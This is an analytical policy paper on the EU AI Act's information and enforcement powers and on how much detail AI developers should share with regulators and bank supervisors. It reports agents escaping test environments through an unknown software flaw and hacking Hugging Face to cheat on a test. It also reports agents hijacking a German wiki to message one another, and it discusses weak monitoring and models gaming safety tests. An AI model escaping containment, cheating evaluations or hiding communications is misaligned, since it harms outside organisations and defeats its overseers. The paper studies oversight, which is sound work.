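The Commission may appoint outside experts to run the tests, either by choosing them through an open call or by appointing members of the Scientific Panel directly. Before appointing experts, it has to consider their ties to any AI developer over at least the previous 12 months and check their information security. The developer of the model being tested can object to an expert if it gives reasons.

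### Corrective measures and fines

If the Commission is not satisfied, Article 93 allows it to ask the developer to comply with the documentation rules, or to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also ask the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it. If the developer offers commitments of its own, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

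The European Commission's regulation allows it to take interim measures before completing a full investigation in urgent cases where there is a risk of serious damage and prima facie evidence of a breach. These measures can include keeping a model off the market.

Fines under Article 101 can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a developer for breaking the substantive rules, ignoring a request for information, giving a misleading answer, refusing access to a model or disregarding a corrective measure. It must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. The 7% maximum given in a Reuters report of 9 October, carried in Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026), applies to banned uses of AI, such as social scoring, under another part of the Act.

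Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. It has five years from the conduct in question to impose the fine. Each request for information restarts this period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time in court. The company can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. The threat of a fine gives a developer a strong reason to answer carefully, but the process is slow enough that a company disputing a request at every stage might delay its answer until the model was out of date.

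### What signatories of the Code of Practice promise

Under Article 91, the Commission gets information only by asking for it, so it has to know what to ask about. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI partly solves this problem by having developers report without being asked. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Companies that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and others must find another way to show this.

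The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI, but no large Chinese developer. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The Act still applies to developers that did not sign, but the AI Office has to send them a request to get information that a signatory would report without being asked.

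A signatory's main promise is the Model Report, which it prepares for each model with systemic risk. Measures 7.1 to 7.5 of the safety and security chapter set out the contents:

- **The model (7.1).** A high-level description of its architecture, abilities and tendencies, how the developer trained it, how people are expected to use it, and how it differs from the company's other models.
- **The decision to go ahead (7.2).** Why the developer considers the risks acceptable, how much safety margin it has left, and what could make that judgement wrong.
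- **Risks, tests and safeguards (7.3).** The test results, with an account of the tasks, the scoring and the way the testers elicited the model's performance. The developer adds at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and describes its safety and security measures.
- **Outside reviews (7.4).** Any available reports from independent evaluators and security reviewers, as far as confidentiality obligations allow, or an explanation of why no outsider evaluated the model.
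- **Wider changes in risk (7.5).** Anything about the model that changes the general picture, such as a novel architecture that makes models much more capable or efficient, a training technique that makes it easier to spread training over many sites, or reasoning that humans find harder to follow.

The report must describe elicitation, so it goes well beyond high-level disclosure. The Code doesn't specify how precise that description must be. A developer could write that it gave the model a set of hacking tools and several attempts at each task, or it could supply the exact instructions. The information on new architectures and training techniques is commercially sensitive. Anthropic kept some advances out of its public account of Mythos Preview. If advances like those fell into one of Measure 7.5's categories, the developer would have to give the AI Office at least a summary of them.

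Under Measure 7.7, the AI Office gets access to the report by the time the model goes on the market, with only the redactions that national security law requires. The Office may accept the full report up to 15 business days late if the developer has sent an interim version and the Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith. Because the Office learns about a new ability at about the same time as customers do, the report helps it supervise a model already on sale but gives banks and power companies little or no time to prepare before release. The developer generally updates the report at least every six months for its most capable models.

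Measure 9.3 sets deadlines for the first report of a serious incident, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved. The developer has 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights. It has 10 days for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of fundamental rights. It then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

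Finally, signatories promise in Measure 10.1 to keep fuller records that the AI Office can request. These records describe in detail the model's architecture, every evaluation under the Code and its results, and the safety measures. Signatories keep them for at least ten years after the model's launch.

The table compares these promises with what the Commission can compel from any developer the Act covers.

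| Level of detail | Promised by Code signatories | Available to the Commission on demand |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of abilities and risks | Model Report, by launch | Technical documentation |
| Test scores | Model Report, with samples | Evaluation results, for models with systemic risk |
| Test and elicitation methods | Described in the Model Report, with more on request | Evaluation strategies, and further detail needed to judge compliance |
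| Unrepaired flaws in other companies' software | No general promise | Probably only where needed to judge compliance |
| Use of the model | Access for outside evaluators, with exceptions, but none for the AI Office itself | Yes, for an evaluation under Article 92 |
| Weights | None | Yes, where appropriate to the evaluation |

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU. He described the Office's approach until then as "very cooperative". The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which in EU competition law means a request that a company can leave unanswered without a fine. The AI Act makes no such allowance, so a developer that ignored a request because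 of its title would risk a fine.

Reuters reported, in an article carried by Dunya News, that more than 30 companies received a request. The Commission has not named them. Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, confirmed that they included Chinese developers and said the most capable models now come from the United States and China. Mätzler wrote that developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their extra duties. This suggests that some recipients were outside that group.

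In a speech to the Scientific Panel on 9 October, Virkkunen said the first requests had gone to developers of the most advanced models around the world and covered three topics (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The first was security, including whether developers run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of. In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, she listed the topics as "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". The Commission later asked about transparency and copyright as well.

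None of the three topics directly concerns what the models can do. The Commission seems to have started with how well developers look after their models, perhaps because signatories' Model Reports already cover capabilities. An answer about external evaluation could still reveal a good deal about capabilities, depending on how much of the evaluators' findings it included.

The Commission made a second round of requests after AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing over the summer got into the systems of outside organisations, including Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from both companies. The Scientific Panel held a special meeting the same day about incidents in which developers lost control of models, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. In this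 case, the Commission used its legal power because voluntary disclosure had fallen short. Both companies had already given the AI Office documents, but the Office found them insufficient, Constantin wrote, citing Euronews.

A Commission spokesperson said the questions concerned the number of incidents, where the EU was affected, and how the developers had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarising a report by the news site Rapporteur). The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. A developer could answer most of this without explaining how to reproduce an attack. The monitoring question is more sensitive because a full answer might describe how a model can get past the developer's own controls.

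In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies, which could open that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information. Three campaign groups, joined by researchers and two members of the European Parliament, had urged EU leaders in an open letter to make sure that the Commission went further if necessary, with measures ranging from evaluations to removal from the market and fines. Uuk's newsletter summarised the letter with apparent sympathy, and its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns for stricter AI safety rules.

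### Does the Act cover a model that is not sold in the EU?

The Act applies to developers "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union", wherever the developer is based (consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). An American or Chinese company is covered as soon as it offers a model in the EU. On a narrow reading, a company that keeps a model out of the EU has no obligations to the Commission for that model. Another clause covers products from outside the EU whose output people use inside it, but it refers to AI systems, the finished products built on models, and not to the models themselves.

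In April, Commission spokesman Regnier relied on the Code to argue that Anthropic had duties for Mythos Preview whether or not it offered the model in Europe. Under the Code, signatories should start assessing risks during development. But they only have to give the AI Office a Model Report by the time they place the model on the market, so there is no deadline if they never do. The Code therefore gave Regnier a reasonable basis for asking questions but a much weaker one for expecting documents.

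The wider reading depends on what "placing on the market" means. The Act defines it as the first supply of a model for distribution or use on the Union market "in the course of a commercial activity", whether for payment or free. The definition doesn't require the model to be on sale to the public, so supplying it to a few selected companies could be enough. In June Anthropic expanded Glasswing to organisations in eight European countries. If any of them used Mythos Preview inside the EU, the Commission has a good argument that the model was on the EU market from then on. Anthropic could reply that a defensive security programme, in which it pays for much of the usage, isn't a commercial activity. That seems hard to maintain, because Anthropic sells access to its other models and the definition includes free supply.

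The Act is less clear about models that never leave the company. According to its introductory recitals, the duties should not apply to a developer's own model used "for purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. This implies that the duties might apply if the internal use is essential to a product, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models take that view. A developer that kept a powerful model in-house but used it to run a service for European customers could therefore come under the Act without offering them the model itself.

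When a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, as several Chinese companies do, it has clearly made the model available in Europe, so the market test lets the Commission ask about it. A developer that holds back a more dangerous dual-use model can argue that the Commission has no authority over it. This makes some sense for safety, because a model that strangers can't use is less likely to do harm. But the Commission's legal right to information may therefore be weakest while only the developer and a few partners know what a new model can do.

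### Does it cover a model still being tested?

The summer's incidents made the dispute urgent. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that they raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thought its drafters had never envisaged agents escaping during tests, and called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an escaped agent had been put into service. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays his comments and the Commission's reply.

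An unnamed Commission official accepted part of this, telling Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." But the official said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and "has an impact on the EU market", and that this had happened with Hugging Face. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Virkkunen went further, telling Reuters that the Act covers a model's entire lifecycle.

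The official's distinction makes sense as policy, since people outside the laboratory need protection whether or not the model is for sale, but it is harder to find in the text of the Act. The exclusion covers activities before a model is placed on the market, and it does not end when something goes wrong. Its exception for "testing in real world conditions" doesn't cover an accidental break-in by an agent on the internet, because the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, to gather data on whether it meets the rules.

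The Commission has better support in Article 55, which requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of those models. The word "development" suggests that what happens before launch can matter. According to the recitals, systemic risks can arise throughout a model's lifecycle. Scannell's side can point out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. On that view, the duty to manage the risks of development begins only once the model is on the market, but it then covers how the developer built the model.

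One way to reconcile these provisions is to tie the requests to the models that OpenAI and Anthropic already sell in Europe. Both companies have duties for those models, including security and risk management, and they presumably use much of the same staff, procedures and test environments for the next generation. Information about how an agent escaped can therefore help the Commission judge whether the company's practices are adequate for the models on sale, even if the agent itself was exempt. Article 91 requires only that the information be necessary for assessing compliance with the Act, so on this reading the requests look fairly secure legally.

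A fine for the escape itself would be more vulnerable to legal challenge. Stanciuc reported that, according to the people who spoke to Bloomberg, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The exclusion is strongest for that kind of research. The Commission would have to persuade the EU's courts either that the exclusion does not cover a model that gets out of the laboratory or that the failure concerned a model already on the market. If it found that a company had given an incomplete or misleading answer, it could avoid the question by fining the company for that instead. No court can rule until the Commission takes a decision that a developer can challenge.

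## Why tell foreign supervisors, and how much detail do they need?

Unlike the European Commission, most of the authorities that took an interest in Mythos, such as central banks, depend on what a developer chooses to tell them. The main arguments for telling them something are that harm crosses borders, that banks and utilities need time to prepare, that people have a claim to know about risks others impose on them, and that governments with the same facts would make fewer conflicting demands. These arguments differ in strength and in how much detail they justify sharing.

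### Harm crosses borders while knowledge stays at home

A model tested in California can break into computers in other countries. In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to escape a test environment and reach the internet. They then hacked into Hugging Face's live systems to cheat on the test, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. In the spring, OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki and used it to pass messages to one another, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Virkkunen has warned that such incidents are often international and likely to recur, according to Uuk, who cites the Financial Times.

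Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. But Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to an earlier report that OpenAI notified the EU of the hack under the AI Act. Benifei may therefore be objecting to who heard first rather than to a failure to notify the EU. OpenAI also filed a report on the wiki, though the Commission would not say when it received the report.

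These cases mostly support reporting incidents promptly, which EU law already requires. They are weaker evidence for describing a model's abilities in advance. A warning in June that OpenAI's models were good at breaking out of networks might have led companies like Hugging Face to watch more closely for automated intruders. The warning would not have helped the maker of the third-party software, because nobody had yet found the flaw.

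The argument also doesn't limit which governments a developer should warn. A model that finds flaws in every major operating system affects every country, including those whose governments would be willing to use the findings in attacks. So the more governments a developer warns for this reason, the less detail it can safely include.

### Banks and utilities need time to prepare

Supervisors have a more practical reason to want information. Other developers will soon have similar models, some with weaker safeguards, and banks could repair their systems before then. In June, Anthropic expected many companies to catch up within 6 to 12 months.

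Such forecasts are very uncertain. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that better training methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If that factor is r, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power will reach the leader's present level in log 10 ÷ log r years, which is about 25 months if r is 3 and about 7 months if r is 60. This calculation ignores new chips and stolen or published weights, all of which would shorten the wait. Barnett also notes that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processors can run on just a few, so a published model can spread quickly.

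In July the European Central Bank gave eurozone banks four months to strengthen their defences. The deadline fell in November, just before the earliest date in Anthropic's forecast. The ECB could have set this deadline using only what Anthropic had published. That is good evidence that a summary is enough for planning, but it leaves open what a private briefing would have added.

The main reason to tell foreign supervisors early is to give banks more time to prepare. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview six weeks before the public announcement, and those six weeks would be useful to a bank that has to order and test new equipment. But an early briefing is worthwhile only if the recipient can act on it quickly. The extra time matters less if the supervisor then takes three months to issue instructions, as the ECB did, although it had been talking to banks' risk officers in the meantime.

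### People exposed to a risk have a claim to know

A depositor in Lisbon did not choose to have an American company train a model that can break into banks, but will suffer if their bank's systems fail. Many people would say this gives the depositor a claim to know about the risk, even if they can do little with the information.

This seems right, but the claim is only to a warning. A family living below a dam should know that the dam might fail and where to go if it does. The family has no claim to know where a saboteur should put explosives, and its neighbours would have good reason to object if the dam's owner shared that information.

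The claim also belongs to the depositor rather than the central bank. A confidential briefing satisfies it only if the central bank passes on the warning or makes the depositor safer. A public summary satisfies it more directly and reaches people whose governments no developer has briefed. Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund, told reporters in the spring that the international monetary system lacked the protections it would need against a sustained AI-assisted attack, The Next Web reported. Most of the fund's member countries have no institute that could test a model. The moral argument therefore favours publishing a good summary over giving a better one only to EU regulators.

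### Shared facts might reduce conflicting demands

In April and May, the Bundesbank wanted Anthropic to let European banks use Mythos, while the White House was blocking wider access. If all the governments involved had the same facts, their requests might conflict less.

Shared facts would have resolved some of this disagreement. According to The Next Web, the White House's two concerns were misuse and the lack of the facilities, access controls and monitoring needed for a larger group of users. A foreign regulator that knew how Anthropic monitored its existing users could at least have discussed the second concern on its merits. But much of the disagreement was about interests, such as which country should get a scarce tool first, and test results can't settle that. The US Treasury, for example, had asked for Mythos to find flaws in its own systems while Washington was restricting its distribution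 to others.

A more modest version of the argument is stronger. A developer that gives every authority the same document, with the model version and test conditions, can answer many questions once instead of thirty times and avoid disputes like the one over the two versions of Mythos Preview. There is little evidence so far that this makes governments agree, so the argument supports a common format more than it supports disclosure itself.

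### What would a bank supervisor do with the information?

Information is useful for a decision only if it could change that decision. A bank supervisor has to decide which systems banks should fix first, how quickly they should install patches, which banks the rules should cover and when the deadline should be. Most of the facts that could change these decisions are not dangerous to share.

The supervisor needs to know what kinds of software are affected. Anthropic's statement that Mythos Preview had found flaws in every major operating system and browser is too broad for setting priorities, since banks use all of these. The ages of some flaws are more useful, because they give a supervisor reason to doubt that old, much-reviewed software is safe. The Next Web mentions a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a strong reputation for security, and a 16-year-old flaw in FreeBSD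 that let an attacker run code remotely. It would also help to know whether the model does much worse when it can't read a program's source code. If so, a bank's own private software may be less urgent than the open-source components around it. A developer could share this in one sentence without naming any flaws.

Speed matters because attackers study published repairs to work out what was wrong, then attack anyone who has not installed them. If a bank takes B days to install a repair and attackers take A days to build an attack, the bank is exposed for B − A days. For example, if banks take 30 days and attackers take 20, banks are exposed for 10 days. If a model cuts the attackers' time to 1 day, the exposure rises to 29 days, and banks would have to install repairs within 11 days to bring it back to 10. The supervisor needs only a rough value for A, because a difference between one day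 and two would barely change the rule, while a difference between one day and twenty would change it a lot.

While attacks are expensive, criminals will concentrate on banks with a lot to steal, but once attacks are cheap they can also target small savings banks and their suppliers. The relevant figure is the cost of a successful attack, which is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. From the first version of Mythos Preview to the second, the average number of attempts needed to take over the AI Security Institute's simulated corporate network fell from just over three to fewer than two. If attempts cost the same, the cost of a successful attack halved. A real bank's defences would raise that cost, but a supervisor can use this kind of trend when deciding whether small banks should follow the same rules as large ones.

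The supervisor also needs to know when rivals will match the model, because this sets the deadline. A developer's estimate is useful even though outsiders can make their own, because the developer knows whether the new ability came from general improvements that others are likely to repeat or from something harder to copy. It can give a range of dates without describing the technique.

The number of upcoming software repairs is easy to overlook. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox after a single evaluation with Mythos Preview, according to The Next Web. A bank gets its software from many suppliers, and if several release this many repairs in the same month, the bank may not have enough people to test and install them. The Next Web interpreted FINMA's warning as a concern that the number of findings would overwhelm banks' incident teams. A supervisor who expected so many repairs could tell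 banks to hire people or postpone other projects.

Attack code would not change any of these decisions. If Firefox had a flaw, a supervisor would tell banks to update the browser whether or not the supervisor had a working attack. The browser's maker may need the code to understand the flaw. Security testers that a bank hires to attack its systems may also want it, but a supervisor's file is a poor source for it.

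The supervisor also needs only limited detail about elicitation methods, the instructions and tools that testers use to get a model's best performance. It should know whether the testers tried hard and whether results were still improving when they stopped. The AI Security Institute has reported publicly on whether results were still improving. The exact instructions and tools would not change any rule for banks.

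One exception is when a product that many banks use has a serious flaw and no fix exists. The supervisor may want banks to isolate the product or switch it off, and for this it needs the product's name, the severity of the flaw and a temporary workaround. Even the name could help attackers find the flaw, so sharing it goes beyond high-level disclosure. The product's maker is usually in a better position to warn its customers. If it can't or won't, an AI developer could reasonably tell the supervisor about that one flaw, still without the attack code.

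The main argument for high-level disclosure is that a few pages can hold nearly everything that would change a bank supervisor's decisions, while most of the material that would help an attacker would not affect those decisions. This holds even if the supervisor can be trusted to keep secrets, because a central bank has no use for attack code.

### What do other authorities need?

The argument applies fairly well to supervisors of power and water companies. Industrial equipment often takes longer to replace than office computers, so these supervisors need earlier notice more than greater detail. They also need updates. For example, Mythos Preview's early failure on the AI Security Institute's test range with industrial computers might have reassured a power regulator, but by May a newer version had completed it.

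For other purposes, a summary is not enough:

| Purpose | What the authority needs | Is a summary enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Warning the public and businesses | Kinds of software, severity, what to do | Yes |
| Setting rules and deadlines for banks or utilities | Kinds of software, speed, cost, number of repairs, when rivals catch up | Yes, except for urgent flaws without a repair |
| Advising a government on the pace of progress | Comparable scores, with versions and test conditions | Partly, since an institute may want to run its own tests |
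| Judging whether a developer obeys the law | Test methods and results, safeguards, incident records | No |
| Repairing a product | The specific flaw, often with proof that an attack works | No |

One authority may appear in several rows. ENISA, for example, might need a summary for a public warning one week and a specific finding for a repair the next. The purpose of sharing is therefore a better guide to how much detail to share than the authority receiving it.

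### Can a supervisor trust a summary?

The strongest objection to high-level disclosure is that the recipient can't check it. A supervisor with only a summary has to trust the developer about which of a model's capabilities are real and which of its safeguards work. Developers have reasons to overstate impressive capabilities to attract customers and investors, and to understate dangerous ones to avoid regulators' attention.

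One review offers some evidence of how much the missing details can matter. In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report that rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) as low. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reviewed that claim using Anthropic's fuller internal version of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low. But they thought this was mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. Seeing examples left out of the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

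The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues relied on a single document, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted what they wrote, although it made no redactions. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic gave a second team a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. These reviewers also agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but they found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

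METR had been more critical of an earlier report, in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's reviewers saw non-public material and concluded in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this claim.

Neither review of the August report overturned Anthropic's main conclusion, but both made the reasons for it look weaker. A supervisor who relied on the conclusion would have been right, as far as METR could tell, but one who relied on the description of the safeguards would have been too confident. This is a problem for high-level disclosure, because a summary is supposed to cover safeguards.

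The reviews are less relevant to hacking skill, which is what a bank supervisor mostly wants to know about. Hacking tests have clearer results than tests for loss of control, because a model either retrieves the hidden flag or fails to. Software makers also provide some confirmation when they repair the flaws, as Mozilla did. On loss of control, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that companies do not make structured claims that outsiders can cleanly confirm or refute. More detail might not settle the matter either, because there is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control, and training may simply have taught models to do well on the tests.

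After the summer's incidents, the AI Office found the voluntary documents insufficient, Constantin reported, but nobody has said publicly what was missing from them. Regnier's comments on incident reports give an idea of what the Commission wants. When he confirmed OpenAI's report on the wiki, he said that such reports are "not just a tick-box" and that a company has to be "quite precise and accurate" about the measures it plans to take (as quoted by The Next Web). A document can be precise without including attack methods. "We have improved our monitoring" is vague, whereas "we now monitor every training run, and began on this date" is precise and gives an attacker little help.

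According to Uuk, the campaigners who wrote to EU leaders in November argued that the Act's most demanding obligations depend on what developers declare about themselves, and that the EU should be able to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results. This is a fair criticism of the rules for developers, but it applies less to a central bank that acts on a summary, because the bank is not certifying that anyone has obeyed the law.

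### How well do companies share information with governments?

Supervisors would have more reason to trust developers' summaries if developers had a strong record of telling governments what they know. Researchers have tried to score this record, mostly from public documents.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined 16 companies that had made eight promises to the US government in 2023 and 2024, including one to share information about dangerous abilities and attempts to get around safeguards. They divided the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, one of which was sharing information with government, and looked for public evidence from each company up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

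In the stricter *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graders at SaferAI, a research organisation, compared 12 companies' written safety policies with 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score only 54%. The graders found that phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" limit what regulators can verify.

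Neither total measures how much companies share with governments. OpenAI's 83%, for example, also covers watermarking and support for education, and SaferAI graded what companies had written, not what they did. Wang and colleagues gave a zero when they could not find public evidence, but the companies had never promised to publish most of this information, and some may not be free to reveal what they have told a government. A company could therefore brief officials thoroughly in private and still score zero. The low scores are weak evidence that companies fail to share information, and better evidence that outsiders, including foreign supervisors, can't tell whether they do.

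The promises are also narrow. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) reports that Anthropic's policy in 2025 was to notify a government entity if a model needed stronger protection than its "ASL-2 Standard", the level it used for less dangerous models. Such a notice shows that a model has crossed a risk threshold, but not how a bank in another country should respond. The same indicator lists an agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A developer's competitors may therefore hear about a new danger before a foreign central bank does.

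### When is an unchecked summary good enough?

A supervisor can often act sensibly on a claim it can't check, because believing an exaggerated claim does much less harm than believing an understated one. If a developer exaggerates what its model can do, banks spend money on repairs sooner than they had to, but most of those repairs were worth making anyway. If the developer understates what the model can do, banks stay exposed. The supervisor should therefore be readier to act on an alarming summary than to relax because of a reassuring one.

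This reasoning holds for orders that are useful whatever the model can do, such as faster repairs, but not for drastic ones. A supervisor that told banks to disconnect their payment systems based on a developer's unsupported claim could cause the disruption it feared. Repeated false alarms would also make banks ignore later warnings. Before giving a drastic order, the supervisor needs someone to check the claim, which does not always require giving the supervisor the dangerous details.

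### Who would read the details?

Some defenders of high-level disclosure reply that detail is useless to an authority without the staff to assess it. Evaluation logs can run to thousands of pages, and a reader who has never tested a model may miss the important line, yet the authority still has to protect the files.

The AI Office is better staffed than most foreign regulators. Its AI safety unit had over 40 people in June. In late July, Stan counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. A few days later, the office was adding 38 people to monitor companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, according to AsiaOne's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). These figures may overlap, so adding them together could count some people twice.

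The first requests for information went to more than 30 companies, so the office has roughly one evaluator per company. Not all of these companies make dangerous models, so the office can concentrate on a few. But one team would have to read the files, run tests and keep up with new versions every few months. By October, critics were attacking the Commission over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

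National authorities are further behind. 高 reported that by March, seven months after the deadline, only 8 of the EU's 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact for enforcing the AI Act. Contact points don't test models, but a developer would hardly know where to send a sensitive file in a country that hasn't named one.

Many authorities are short of staff, but that is a reason to choose recipients carefully rather than to withhold details from everyone. A small team with the right document can learn something important if its members know what to look for. For example, three METR reviewers with one internal report found that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it had appeared.

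Supervisors can also get help from outside experts. The Commission can call on its Scientific Panel, and a central bank, which has no such panel, could ask an AI security institute. Uuk noted that Virkkunen has called for closer cooperation between these national bodies. An institute that had already tested a model could tell a central bank whether the developer's summary was accurate, so the bank would not have to hold the test data.

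## What harm could detailed information do if it leaked?

A regulator might lose a developer's file to a hacker, send it to the wrong person, or employ someone who sells it. The damage depends on what is in the file. A leaked summary would mostly cause embarrassment, but a criminal could use a leaked exploit for unpatched software the same day.

### Four routes from information to harm

Specific findings, the fourth of the six levels of detail, would do harm fastest if they leaked. An attacker who gets a description of an unrepaired flaw doesn't need an AI model, only the skill to turn the description into an attack. If the file includes working attack code, the attacker needs little skill. The danger falls when the software's maker publishes a repair, but many users install repairs late. Microsoft repaired a flaw in Windows in March 2017. A month later, a group calling itself the Shadow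 Brokers published code that exploited it, and in May attackers used that code to spread the WannaCry ransomware to about 150 countries. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote at the time that the code had been stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA).

Elicitation methods, at the third level, are useless without a capable model, but a method may work on more than one model. A technique that makes Mythos better at hacking might do the same for a model with published weights, which anyone can run without a developer watching for misuse. The leak would add little if the technique were already well known, like the simple set-up that Carlini and colleagues outlined publicly.

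Rivals, including hostile states, can learn from evaluation results which research works. Suppose a laboratory has ten ideas for making a model better at hacking, each takes a month to try, and only one works. The laboratory will need five and a half months on average to find it, or one month if a leaked evaluation reveals which idea worked. Test scores (level 2) show that a capability is possible, and methods (level 3) show how to achieve it. Sometimes a summary is enough to help rivals, because if a developer announces that its model has found a weakness in a type of encryption, others learn that such a weakness exists.

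Security descriptions help thieves plan a break-in. Like technical design, they fit the six levels poorly, because the serious harm comes later, if the thief uses the model (level 5) or copies its weights (level 6). A summary's general account of safeguards is of little use to a thief, who wants to know which machines hold the weights, who can log in and what the monitoring misses. Developers' replies to the AI Office's first questions about security may therefore be more useful to a thief than a full set of test scores, even though the replies contain little about what the models can do.

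| What leaks | Level | What else an attacker needs | When the danger fades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific finding | 4 | Skill, unless the file includes attack code | When users have installed a repair |
| Elicitation method | 3 | Another capable model | When the method is common knowledge |
| Evaluation results | 2 or 3, sometimes 1 | Staff and computing power to repeat the research | When rivals would have got there anyway |
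| Security description | Outside the six, but can lead to 5 or 6 | A way into the developer's systems | When the developer changes its defences |

### How risk grows with the number of recipients

Suppose each of n recipients has a probability p of leaking the file in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that nobody leaks it is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 2%, the chance of at least one leak is 2% for one recipient, about 18% for ten and about 42% for 27, the number of EU member states. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real p.

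The chance of a leak also depends on how long the information stays dangerous. If that is T years, the exponent becomes nT. Ten recipients, each with a 2% yearly chance of leaking, have about a 7% chance of at least one leak in 135 days, the longest Anthropic planned to withhold its April findings after reporting a flaw. Over five years, a plausible time for replacing a widely used kind of encryption, the chance rises to about 64%.

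The least careful recipients account for most of the risk. If nine recipients each have a 1% chance of leaking in a given year and a tenth has a 20% chance, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 27%. Dropping the tenth recipient lowers it to under 9%, while dropping five of the careful ones lowers it only to about 23%.

Leaks also aren't independent. If all 27 governments read the file on one shared platform, a single break-in exposes everyone's copy, but the yearly risk may be closer to 2% than to 42% because there is only one platform to break into. But a spy agency that hears of a valuable file may attack every holder at once, which raises p for all of them. Recipients also pass copies to ministries, contractors and advisers, so n is usually larger than the number of names on the list.

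### When is more detail worth the risk?

Suppose a regulator already has a summary and asks for more detail. Let B be the added benefit of sharing the detail, H the added harm if it leaks while it is still dangerous, and p the probability of such a leak. The expected net benefit of sharing is B − pH, so the detail is worth sharing only if B is greater than pH.

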